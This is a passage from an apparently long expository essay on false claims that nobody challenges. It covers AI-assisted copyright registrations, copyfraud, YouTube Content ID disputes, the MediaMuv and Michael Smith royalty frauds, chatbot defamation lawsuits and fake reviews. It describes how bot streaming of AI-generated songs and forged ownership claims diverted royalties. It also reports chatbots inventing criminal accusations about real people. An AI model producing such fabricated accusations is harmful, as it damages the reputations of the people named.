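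Kashtanova's lawyer pointed out that "Midjourney" was printed on the cover. The Office answered that this did not amount to telling it that a machine had made the images. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

Publicity alerted the Office to a second case. Jason Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* without mentioning Midjourney, but the picture was already famous as an AI image that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. When the examiner asked, Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts. He would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim, and the Office refused registration in 2023.

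Nothing in either application showed that AI had been used, and no rival author complained. An artist who had said less publicly, and whose picture was less famous, would probably have kept a full registration.

Since March 2023 the US Copyright Office has required applicants to say which parts of a work AI generated, unless those parts are trivial. In a January 2025 report on copyright and AI, it said that it had registered hundreds of works whose applicants had disclosed AI material. The Office registers hundreds of thousands of works a year, so either few applicants use AI for more than trivial parts or many don't disclose it. The Office can't tell which from its records. Applicants have a reason not to disclose AI material, because doing so reduces their protection and omitting it has no consequences unless somebody finds out.

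Courts in China and Europe have ruled on copyright claims by people who admitted using AI. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court upheld a man's copyright in a picture of a young woman that he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings, and could show how. Claimants without such records have done worse. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because she could not reproduce the process that had produced them, and the Beijing court turned down a claimant who offered only a reconstruction made afterwards. In a 2023 case in Prague, a man sued a law firm for copying a picture he said he had made with the generator DALL-E. He lost, partly because his own word was the only evidence that he had written the prompt.

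Asking claimants for records moves the burden of proof back onto them, which would also help against people who hide their use of AI. But it only works once a case reaches court, and a model that can produce a finished picture can probably also produce plausible sketches for it.

### Copyfraud

Long before image generators existed, people were making ownership claims that no rival could contest. In a 2006 article in the *New York University Law Review*, the law professor Jason Mazzone used the term copyfraud for claiming copyright in public domain works. His examples included copyright notices on modern reprints of Shakespeare's plays and on Beethoven's piano scores. Anyone may copy such works because no one owns them, so they have no owner to defend them. US law makes a fraudulent copyright notice a crime punishable by a fine of up to $2,500, but prosecutors hardly ever bring a case, and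 the statute gives members of the public no right to sue.

False copyright claims harm people who pay for a licence they don't need, or who give up a project because they can't afford one. Occasionally one of them challenges a claim in court. The music publisher Warner/Chappell collected about $2 million a year for the use of "Happy Birthday to You", based partly on a 1935 registration. Jennifer Nelson, who was making a documentary about the song, paid $1,500 for a licence and then sued in 2013. Two years later a judge ruled that the company had no valid claim to the lyrics, and it agreed to pay $14 million to settle. In the preceding decades, most people who wanted to use the song had paid the fee or done without, because a lawsuit would have cost far more than the fee.

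The photographer Carol Highsmith had given thousands of her pictures to the Library of Congress for anyone to use. In 2015 she received a demand for $120 for showing one of them on her own website. She sued Getty Images, which had been offering her pictures for licence. Although she had taken the photographs, she no longer owned them, which made it hard for her to object, and a federal judge dismissed her copyright claims.

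In countries where purely machine-made material has no copyright, a false claim to AI output resembles copyfraud, because the claimant charges people for something they could have copied for free. It is harder to expose because a new picture has no older copy to look up, while anyone who doubts a publisher's claim to *Hamlet* can find an edition from 1603.

### How Content ID handles a claim

Copyfraud now also occurs on video platforms, sometimes by accident. A music professor named Kaiser posted a video that used an old recording in the public domain in Germany, and received a copyright claim within three minutes. He then set up a test account and uploaded more copyright-free music. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, he soon received claims for Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

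YouTube uses software called Content ID to find copies of songs and films in the videos people upload. The system handled 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 7,626 rightsholders had access to the system and 4,454 used it, yet they accounted for more than 99% of copyright actions on the site.

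A rightsholder with access gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of a song, and chooses what should happen to videos that contain it. YouTube can block such a video, or leave it up and pay the rightsholder advertising income from it. Rightsholders chose payment for over 90% of claims in 2025. Grosse Ruse-Khan argues in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that critics have concentrated on blocking and neglected these payments. The neglect is understandable, because blocking annoys a video's maker at once, but the maker may not notice diverted income.

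Software then compares each upload with the reference files and makes a claim when it finds a match. A match shows that the video contains the recording, but not that the claimant owns it. The system presumes that whoever delivered the file is the owner. YouTube staff look for suspicious reference files and can remove them, which also releases every claim based on them. A bad file can do more harm than an ordinary complaint because it can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own, and the system made claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

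The uploader receives a notice, often before she publishes the video. She can cut the music, accept the claim or dispute it. According to YouTube's transparency report, a dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim before it lapses.

If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to drop the claim or formally request the video's removal. A removal can put a copyright strike on her account. She can then file a counter notification, a legal statement that she is entitled to use the material. YouTube restores the video unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has gone to court.

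For most of this process, the claimant decides objections to its own claim. YouTube justifies this by saying it isn't a court and can't tell who owns a song or who has a licence. The uploader wins if the claimant doesn't respond, which partly offsets the claimant's advantage.

The company's report on the second half of 2023 gives the number of claims at each step. The table converts those numbers to rates per million claims.

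| Outcome, July to December 2023 | Per million claims |
|---|---|
| Uploader did not challenge the claim | 995,793 |
| Uploader disputed it | 4,114 |
| Claimant released the disputed claim or let it lapse | 2,731 |
| Uploader appealed, with or without a dispute first | 176 |
| Appeal succeeded | 96 |
| Uploader filed a counter notification | 3 |

About 94% of the uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal.

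### What the dispute figures leave out

In 2025 uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. These two rates, alone or together, don't show what share of all claims were false.

Successful disputes came to about 8.7 million, or 0.35% of all claims. The share of false claims would be no higher than that if every unchallenged claim were sound, and about two-thirds if unchallenged claims were as weak as disputed ones. Neither assumption is believable. Undisputed claims should be sounder on average, because people are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case. But some uploaders don't dispute false claims because they earn nothing from their videos and don't care who gets the advertising income, and others probably don't because they worry about a strike or don't understand the notice.

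A successful dispute also doesn't establish that the claim was false, because a dispute succeeds if the claimant misses the 30-day deadline or decides that a home video isn't worth pursuing.

The most important gap concerns claims that identify the song correctly but name the wrong owner, because the dispute system relies on the uploader to object to a claim that wrongs someone else. If a fan uploads a wedding video with somebody else's song on it and a fraudster claims the song, the fan knows that she doesn't own it, so she has little reason to object. The songwriter loses the money but gets no notice because the video isn't his.

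Researchers have tried to measure errors without waiting for disputes. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and checked which ones Content ID flagged. They report an over-enforcement rate of 45%, meaning flags on videos that should have passed. They blame this on copyright trolls, who claim material they have no right to. They also report an under-enforcement rate of 45%, meaning videos that wrongly went unflagged. They attribute the imbalance mainly to YouTube's rules on who gets access to Content ID, and found that it served major record labels better than independent ones.

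Those rates describe test videos that the researchers chose, so they can't simply replace the missing figure. Suppose the same two error rates applied to 1,000 ordinary uploads. If 900 of them contained protected music, Content ID would flag 495 correctly and 45 wrongly, and 8% of its claims would be false. If only 100 did, it would flag 55 correctly and 405 wrongly, and 88% would be false. The audit still shows that many claims can be wrong even when very few are disputed.

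YouTube does estimate fraud among removal requests made through its public web form, which anyone can use. Its staff review these requests, and in 2025 they judged more than 6% to be probable false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for YouTube's other removal tools. Vetting may keep most cheats out of those tools, which are restricted, or reviewers may catch fewer of them there.

### MediaMuv and 50,000 real songs

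Jose Teran, who ran a recording studio in Phoenix, and Webster Batista, a singer and video director, got past the vetting with a company called MediaMuv. They looked for Latin music that wasn't yet earning money on YouTube and claimed it as theirs. In April 2017 they signed a contract with AdRev, a firm that manages rights on YouTube for clients without their own access. As proof of ownership, they sent AdRev and YouTube three forged management contracts. Teran later admitted to false claims on more than 50,000 titles, which brought in about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023).

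Every one of those songs had an owner who could object, but most of the owners did not know about the theft. Edgar Rueda, who managed several of the musicians, told Billboard that one of his acts had lost about $65,000 and that "we didn't even know there was money there". A representative of Anuel AA, a Puerto Rican star, learned of the theft when Billboard's reporter called. The average title yielded less than $470 over the whole scheme, too little to pay for a lawyer. Small artists also had no access to the tools that would have shown them who was collecting.

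Some people noticed almost immediately. The Florida newspaper New Times reported that by 17 May 2017 users were complaining about MediaMuv on a YouTube help forum, where a moderator told them to file a formal complaint. Billboard's investigation of the case, *How Did Two Unknown Latin Music Operators Make 23 Million From YouTube* (2022), describes how a rights manager it calls Gabriel found MediaMuv claiming a client's song in May 2017. He wrote to YouTube on 24 May, and the company thanked him and said it would help look into the matter.

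Gabriel went on to find hundreds of false claims. Each time he objected, AdRev promised to fix the entry and give back pay to his client. AdRev's president called the claims clerical errors. When Gabriel asked whether AdRev would ever demand proof of ownership for the whole catalogue, a manager replied that AdRev would fix wrong claims as they came up. In another dispute, Teran told AdRev to send him the artist who had complained and said they could settle it before a federal judge.

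Gabriel's objections therefore led at most to corrections one song at a time, while the presumption protected MediaMuv's claims to the other songs. A court might have treated a run of proven falsehoods as a reason to doubt those claims too. AdRev had a motive not to doubt them, because it earned a commission on the royalties it collected. Its president wrote in March 2018 that, given the size of the catalogue, "we feel pretty comfortable".

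The criminal case came from the US tax authority, the IRS, which was examining MediaMuv by August 2019. Billboard could not find out what prompted the examination. A Twitter account devoted to exposing the company had been tagging the IRS in its posts since 2018, but no evidence links the posts to the examination. A grand jury indicted both men in November 2021, and AdRev paid MediaMuv another $285,344 about two weeks later. Teran received a 70-month sentence and Batista a 46-month sentence.

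The authorities then invited victims to come forward, and roughly 800 artists did, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. The court ordered restitution of $3,365,352.85, about 14% of what the men had taken, even after a conviction, a public appeal and help from the record industry's trade association. Some of the rest may be payments that AdRev had already corrected, but many artists probably never heard that they could claim.

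### Michael Smith and the shared pool

Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, stole from the same kind of business without claiming anyone else's song. He opened thousands of accounts on Spotify, Apple Music and other services under invented names, and had software play his own tracks on them continuously. In October 2017 he worked out the income in an email to himself. He had 1,040 accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that was $3,307 a day and about $1.2 million a year.

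Michael Smith needed many songs because too many plays of any one would alert the streaming services. Spread over 50 songs, 661,440 daily streams would come to about 13,000 plays each, which is conspicuous for an unknown artist. Over 50,000 songs, they would come to about 13 each. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), quotes his emails on the subject, including one from 2018 that asked for "a TON of songs fast". His own catalogue was too small, so he tried using a music publicist's catalogue and then selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

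In 2018 Smith turned to the head of an AI music company, who began sending him thousands of tracks a week. Under a contract signed the next year, the company would supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month in return for the greater of $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue. He gave the songs random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 the scheme was bringing in about $110,000 a month.

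Smith's bots did the fake listening, and he was running them before he had any AI songs. AI removed the limit on how many streams he could hide. The tracks didn't need to be good, since almost nobody would hear them, and no one would recognise them as copies of their own work.

The money still came from other musicians. A streaming service sets aside a share of its revenue for royalties and divides it according to each song's share of the streams. For example, a hypothetical service with a monthly pool of $100 million and 20 billion real streams would pay half a cent per stream. If a cheat added 200 million fake streams, he would collect about $990,000, ignoring the subscription fees his bots pay. A musician with a million real streams would receive $4,950 instead of $5,000. Her statement wouldn't show the missing $50, and even if it did, she wouldn't know who was responsible.

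The warnings about Smith came from companies that could see streaming data for many artists at once. In March 2018 a distributor, a firm that delivers music to streaming services, told him that one of his songs fitted the pattern of streaming abuse. That October it said it would withdraw his releases. A streaming platform reached the same conclusion in March 2019. Smith denied everything each time. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit that collects songwriters' royalties from US streaming services, asked how he could produce so much music so quickly, and Smith and his representatives denied using AI. The Collective says it spotted the fraud early and kept its own royalties from being diverted, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

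This inspection caught him without a complaint from any musician. Stopping him still took years because one company's refusal did not bind the others. In March 2023, five years after the first warning, he promised another distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit about $8 million, less than the $10 million in the indictment. On 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, reports that Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. The scheme had almost no effect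 on any one musician, as the example shows, but it did affect musicians as a group.

| | MediaMuv | Michael Smith |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Ownership of other people's songs | That real people were listening |
| Works used | Over 50,000 existing songs | Hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs |
| Proceeds | About $23.4 million | Over $8 million |
| Who lost money | Identifiable artists | Everyone paid from the pool |
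| Who raised the alarm | Artists, uploaders and a rights manager | Distributors, a platform and a royalty collector |
| Prison terms | 70 and 46 months | 18 months |

The two cases can't establish which kind of fraud is easier to stop. MediaMuv's victims complained within weeks, yet the men went on collecting for more than four years. Smith's scheme lasted about seven. But MediaMuv's accusers could point to songs and, eventually, to individual losses that a court could repay. It is hard to see who would have started a case against Smith if his distributors and the Collective had not been analysing streams.

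### AI uploads on Deezer

Smith's supplier agreed to provide at most 10,000 songs a month. Deezer, a French streaming service, now receives that many fully AI-generated tracks in under three hours. The company reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks attract only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent.

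The figures rely on Deezer's own software to detect AI music and fake listening, so they leave out whatever it misses. Even so, they suggest that much of the little listening AI tracks receive comes from people using Smith's method. They don't show that most uploaders are cheats, since a few large operations could account for the fake streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that nobody plays.

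Deezer labels the tracks it detects as AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations, without waiting for a complaint. The label, like a result from software that detects machine-written text, can't show whether anyone is lying. Someone who uses bots to stream songs he recorded himself gets no label, so Deezer has to detect that fraud from the streaming activity.

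## Defamation

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and only the injured person can sue over it. Most of MediaMuv's victims could have objected if they had known about the theft, but a false statement can be widely known and do great harm without giving anyone the right to sue for defamation.

### What a claimant must show

The rules vary between countries, but the Delaware judge Meghan Adams gives a typical list of what a claimant must prove in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a case about an activist's complaint over Google's chatbots. In Delaware, a claimant must show that the statement was defamatory, that it reached a third party, that it referred to the claimant, that the third party would understand it as defamatory, and that it caused injury.

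The third requirement excludes the most people. Courts treat a statement about a group as referring to its members only if the group is small or the wording points to someone in particular. In 1952 a federal judge in New York ruled on claims over a book that made sexual allegations about the staff of the Neiman-Marcus department store in Dallas. He let all nine of the store's models sue, along with 15 of its 25 salesmen. He dismissed the claims of 30 saleswomen because the store employed 382 saleswomen, and no reader would take the remark to be about any one of them. American judges have rarely allowed claims by members of groups much larger than 25, so normally no one can sue over a lie about nurses or the residents of a city.

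In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, the person defamed must also be alive. Relatives can sue only if the statement harms their own reputations. If someone publishes an AI-written biography that falsely describes a dead surgeon as a murderer, her children cannot sue over it in an English court unless it also damages their reputations. In Germany, however, disparaging the memory of the dead is a crime, and relatives can ask for a prosecution.

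Usually no one can sue for defamation over a falsehood about an event, a medicine or an invented person. A drug company can sue someone who lies about its product, but no one's reputation suffers when a website says that a herb cures diabetes. Patients who stopped taking insulin because they believed the website may be able to sue whoever sold them the herb, but not for defamation.

People can sue over a false account of an event when it accuses them of something. The American broadcaster Alex Jones spent years claiming that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was staged. Bereaved parents could sue because he had accused them of faking their children's deaths, and juries awarded them and other claimants more than $1 billion. If he had invented a massacre at a school that does not exist, no parents could have sued him.

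Most claimants in the United States must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, meaning the publisher took less care than a reasonable one would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court created that standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. In mid-2026 it turned down an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz that could have led it to reconsider the standard, according to Techdirt. English courts are easier on claimants because they presume a defamatory statement is false, so the publisher must prove it true.

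### What a chatbot changes

A newspaper prints the same accusation for every reader, so someone who knows the accused person may well see it and tell her. A chatbot composes each answer for one user. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a chatbot predicts likely words and seldom copies from a source, so it may invent something new each time someone asks. ChatGPT 3.5 produced the false claim that a court had found Lemley himself liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he had written academic articles about them.

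A person defamed by a chatbot can easily not know about it. Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot about a nurse who has applied for a job, reads the false claim that she lost her licence for stealing drugs, and hires someone else. The manager has no reason to tell the nurse why, and she could not find the conversation by searching the web.

Asking the chatbot about herself may not help the nurse either. It may give her a correct answer, and even if it repeats the false claim, she can show only that she read it herself, while defamation requires that someone else did. The company's records might identify another reader, but she would normally have to sue before a judge ordered the company to hand them over.

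### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought one of the first lawsuits over a chatbot's answer. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. That version of ChatGPT could not open links, and it said so in its first reply. When Riehl pasted the link again, it summarized an imaginary lawsuit about embezzlement instead. In further answers it named Walters as the defendant and as the foundation's treasurer, a post he had never held.

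Walters found out because Riehl, the one user who saw the answer, had been his friend for more than ten years. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) adds that Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had the real lawsuit in front of him, so he knew the answer was wrong. The next day both men re-entered Riehl's exact prompts, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. If a stranger had received the same answer, Walters would probably never have heard about it.

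Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds. First, a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl already knew, and Riehl had not believed it. Second, Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no harm, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction. No appeal had been reported by mid-November 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese news article on AI defamation disputes.

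The case was too weak to settle much. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman points out that if the warnings alone had been enough to defeat the claim, they would defeat nearly every claim like it. A better test would be a case in which a hospital manager believed a chatbot's false answer about a nurse.

### How other people found out

| Who | False statement | How they found out | State in late 2026 |
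|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | He went to prison for bribery | Members of the public told him | Threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 but did not |
| Wolf River Electric, Minnesota solar company | The state attorney general had sued it | Customers explained why they had cancelled | Suit against Google in state court |
| Robby Starbuck, US activist | He joined the 2021 riot at the US Capitol | An opponent posted a screenshot of Meta's chatbot | Settled with Meta in August 2025 |
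| Robby Starbuck | He had committed sexual assault and other crimes | He questioned Google's chatbot, and two people later asked him about its answers | Suit against Google going ahead |

Hood had in fact reported the bribery scandal that ChatGPT linked him to. Starbuck was campaigning against Harley-Davidson's diversity policies in 2024 when one of the company's dealers published the answer from Meta's chatbot, hoping to embarrass him. If the dealer had believed the answer but not published it, Starbuck might have learned of it much later or not at all. Under the settlement, he became an adviser to Meta on political bias and errors in its AI.

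In late 2024, Wolf River's sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Former customers said they had learned from Google searches of a lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The company blames Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. In a letter that accompanied its lawsuit against Google, it put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million. People who read the same summary before calling the company probably went to a competitor without ever contacting Wolf River, and those lost sales are much harder to trace than cancelled contracts.

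The court has not yet decided whether Google defamed Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge ruled in January 2026 that it had applied too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

Some people discover false claims about themselves by looking themselves up. In 2025 a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained to his country's data protection authority after he asked ChatGPT about himself and it falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so he didn't need to show that anyone else had read the story or that it had harmed him. People who have no defamation claim can still complain under this law, but it protects only identifiable, living people.

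### Fault and notice

The companies that run chatbots seldom know what any particular answer contains, which makes fault hard to prove. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed basing liability on notice from the victim. Until somebody complains, the company's staff don't know about a false accusation, so a public figure cannot show actual malice. Once the victim has sent them the false statement and the evidence against it, they do know, and if they let the chatbot keep repeating the accusation when they could block it, they are knowingly publishing a falsehood. Volokh also thought that a private person who could prove a loss might sue over negligent design without giving notice first, for example if the company had skipped an easy check on whether quotations were real.

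Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees and concludes that courts need no new statute. On this view, a chatbot's maker is liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if it learned of the falsehood, had a chance to correct it and kept publishing it. The maker can be liable even if no one at the company wrote the words. In a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone company was liable after it printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its directory.

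Relying on notice is a problem with chatbots because their false answers may come back in other words. A newspaper editor can delete an article after a complaint, but a language model contains no article to delete. Starbuck says he complained to Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false statements from the ten weeks after the second letter. They include a rape accusation, a restraining order, a false claim of military service, a conviction from 2001 and a shooting, so a filter for any one of these would have let the rest through.

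James Keene, a former FBI operative, makes a similar complaint about AI Overviews in a federal lawsuit in Illinois. He says Google's summaries stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In June 2026 another stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. The summaries probably confused him with Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer he befriended in prison for the FBI. In September 2026 the judge let part of the case go ahead, and Keene then added the newer statements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

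A company can stop an accusation more reliably by blocking the person's name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name Brian Hood. This prevented the false story about prison, but also true statements about him as a mayor and answers about other people named Brian Hood.

Google objected that Starbuck's lawsuit didn't say what his notice letters contained, that the letters had gone to lawyers and not to the engineers responsible, and that he hadn't explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams rejected all of Google's objections in July 2026 and refused to dismiss the case. A Delaware claimant needs only a possible case at that stage, and it was possible that the right people at Google had read the letters and done nothing. Adams distinguished Walters's case, in which OpenAI had received no warning. She also noted that a Delaware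 claimant doesn't have to show that the reader believed the statement.

The evidence that anyone read the 22 statements is thin. Besides the two people who approached Starbuck, the lawsuit relies on output from Google's chatbot, according to which 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Adams accepted this as possible for now. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to such records, and the number may well be another invention. Starbuck will need better evidence to prove his case, and his proof of actual malice must be clear and convincing.

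Liability without notice would be tougher on developers. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it made things up. Cason replied that this would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they were. Henderson and colleagues argue against both broad liability and broad immunity, and want the law to reward specific measures that make models more reliable. Cason judged OpenAI's care partly by industry practice, but Goldman objects that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets that standard.

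German courts can avoid much of this dispute because they can order a publisher to stop repeating a false statement without finding the publisher at fault. In 2026 a Munich court issued such an order against Google. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam" to people searching for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond. Those who searched with that word got an AI Overview saying that the company was known for dubious business practices. The court found that the software had confused the two firms with others, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. Google had not corrected the summary after the publishers sent it a formal demand to stop (ASIS International, 2026). It is contesting the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

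### The cost of suing

The people and companies who have sued over AI answers include a radio host with a national audience, a political activist, the subject of a television drama, two publishers and a company claiming millions in losses. An ordinary person with a good case would struggle to find a lawyer. American lawyers often take defamation cases in return for about a third of any damages. If the nurse lost $40,000 because of the chatbot's answer and had a 30% chance of winning, a lawyer could expect 0.3 × $40,000 ÷ 3, or $4,000, for what might be years of work. OpenAI's team in the Walters case included at least six lawyers from three firms, and Goldman guesses that a couple of them charged more than $2,000 an hour. A company has reason to spend that much on a small claim, because losing would encourage other people to sue.

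Influential people can sometimes get a correction without suing. In October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from the website where she said the answer had appeared.

### Suits that silence true statements

Defending a defamation case is also expensive, so a rich claimant can sue to suppress a true statement. In 2006 the *Sunday Times* paid the cyclist Lance Armstrong £300,000 to settle a libel suit over an article raising suspicions that he had doped. Under English law the newspaper would have had to prove the allegation, and it didn't think it could. Six years later the US Anti-Doping Agency published evidence that Armstrong had doped for much of his career, and the newspaper sued him to get its money back.

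A claimant may get a story removed without ultimately winning the case. Appin, an Indian company, persuaded an Indian court to make Reuters take down an investigation that described it as a hacking-for-hire business. It then sent demands to other publications that had covered the story. Techdirt, which refused one of these demands, reported that several publications complied, including Lawfare, a US national security website. Reuters eventually had the order overturned and republished its article, but Lawfare's version was still missing passages in September 2026.

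Lawyers call such cases SLAPPs, short for strategic lawsuits against public participation. More than thirty US states let defendants ask for an early dismissal, and many make a claimant who loses at that stage pay the other side's legal costs, so the protection depends on where the claimant sues. Stern (2026) argues for a federal law in *An Arkansas Mom Obtained Public Records About a New Data Center*, citing a woman who faced a lawsuit after obtaining records about a Google project.

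Limits on standing keep some of these suits out of court, but they can also leave nobody able to sue over a lie about an event, even though the liar can sue someone who truthfully accuses him. The British author David Irving denied that the Nazis had murdered Jews in gas chambers at Auschwitz. Nobody could sue him in England for defaming the dead, but he sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, over her description of him as a Holocaust denier. They had to prove that he had distorted the evidence. They won in 2000, but the defence cost about £2 million, and Penguin recovered little of it because Irving went bankrupt.

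If more people could sue over falsehoods, officials could use that power against their critics, as some in Alabama once did. In 1960 the *New York Times* printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King that criticised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and got some details wrong. It did not name L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, but the Alabama courts let him sue anyway and a jury awarded him $500,000. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, state and local officials had brought eleven suits against the newspaper, seeking $5.6 million in total. The Court created the actual malice standard and also held that criticism of a government body does not count as a statement about the official who runs it.

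About a dozen US states have extended the right to sue over one type of falsehood by letting food producers sue over false claims that a product is unsafe, even if the speaker names no company. Texas cattlemen used such a law, among other claims, against the television host Oprah Winfrey after a 1996 programme about mad cow disease. Winfrey won, but only after a trial of several weeks that a local newspaper or an academic could hardly have afforded. A law that let anyone sue over false medical claims would carry the same risk. Patients could use it to challenge a website that promotes a herb for diabetes, but the herb's sellers could also use it against a doctor who had correctly warned that the herb doesn't work.

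## Consumer reviews

A restaurant owner writes two fake reviews, one as a diner who got food poisoning at the restaurant across the street and the other as a diner who loved the owner's restaurant. A review site will usually publish both without checking whether they are true.

The rival will probably read the attack the next morning, because review sites notify businesses of new reviews. She knows her kitchen, can check that night's bookings, and has a strong reason to complain. Nobody has the same knowledge and motive to challenge the praise. It may take a few customers from each nearby restaurant and give some diners a disappointing evening, but none of these people can tell it from an honest compliment.

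A false attack nearly always has a victim who notices it, and the correction rate depends mostly on whether the site believes the victim. The chance that anyone notices false praise is close to zero. False praise is also the more common fraud on at least one large site. Tripadvisor (2025) reports that "review boosting", in which people connected with a business post praise of it, made up 54% of all review fraud in 2024.

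Some criminals extort businesses by posting a run of one-star reviews and demanding money to take them down, so the victim hears from the criminals directly. Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, announced extra protection against review scams on Google Maps, where people posted over a billion reviews in 2025.

### Who can object

A business that objects to a review usually starts by flagging it for the site's staff to look at. The business may struggle to prove its case. A restaurant can show that nobody called Dave booked a table on Friday, but Dave may have walked in without booking. Tripadvisor members disputed 244,000 reviews in 2024, and the company removed 28% of them, according to the Texas television station NBC DFW. Businesses also dispute honest criticism, so that rate doesn't show that the staff judged badly.

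If flagging fails, the business can sue the reviewer for defamation, but it first has to find out who the reviewer is. In the United States, it usually can't sue the site, because federal law protects websites from liability for what their users post.

In theory, competitors can object to false praise. The Lanham Act, a US trademark and advertising law, lets a company sue a rival whose false advertising costs it sales. In 2013 the supplement seller Vitamins Online sued HeartWise over its product labels and Amazon reviews. HeartWise had given away products in return for reviews, and its employees had voted for favourable reviews as "helpful". In 2020 a federal judge in Utah ordered HeartWise to hand over about $9.5 million in profits. Vitamins Online did not have to trace its lost sales, because the two companies had for a time been almost the only significant sellers in their market. If 200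 companies sold much the same phone charger, none could easily show that a rival's fake reviews had cost it sales.

In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) argues that honest sellers have no recourse and are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. She also asks whether platforms profit from leaving fake reviews up. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in doing so, but has made no finding against the company. Amazon does act against some review sellers. In 2022 it sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups that recruited reviewers.

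Sometimes an insider exposes false praise. An email that leaked on Reddit in 2018 showed managers at the skincare company Sunday Riley telling staff to review its products on the retailer Sephora's website and explaining how to hide their identities. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with the company a year later without a fine.

### Fake reviews before generative AI

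Researchers who study fake reviews can't rely on complaints, so they have looked for other evidence. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared hotel reviews on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on Tripadvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, so posting a fake one there meant paying for a room. If owners were cheating, the hotels with the most to gain should have different reviews on the two sites.

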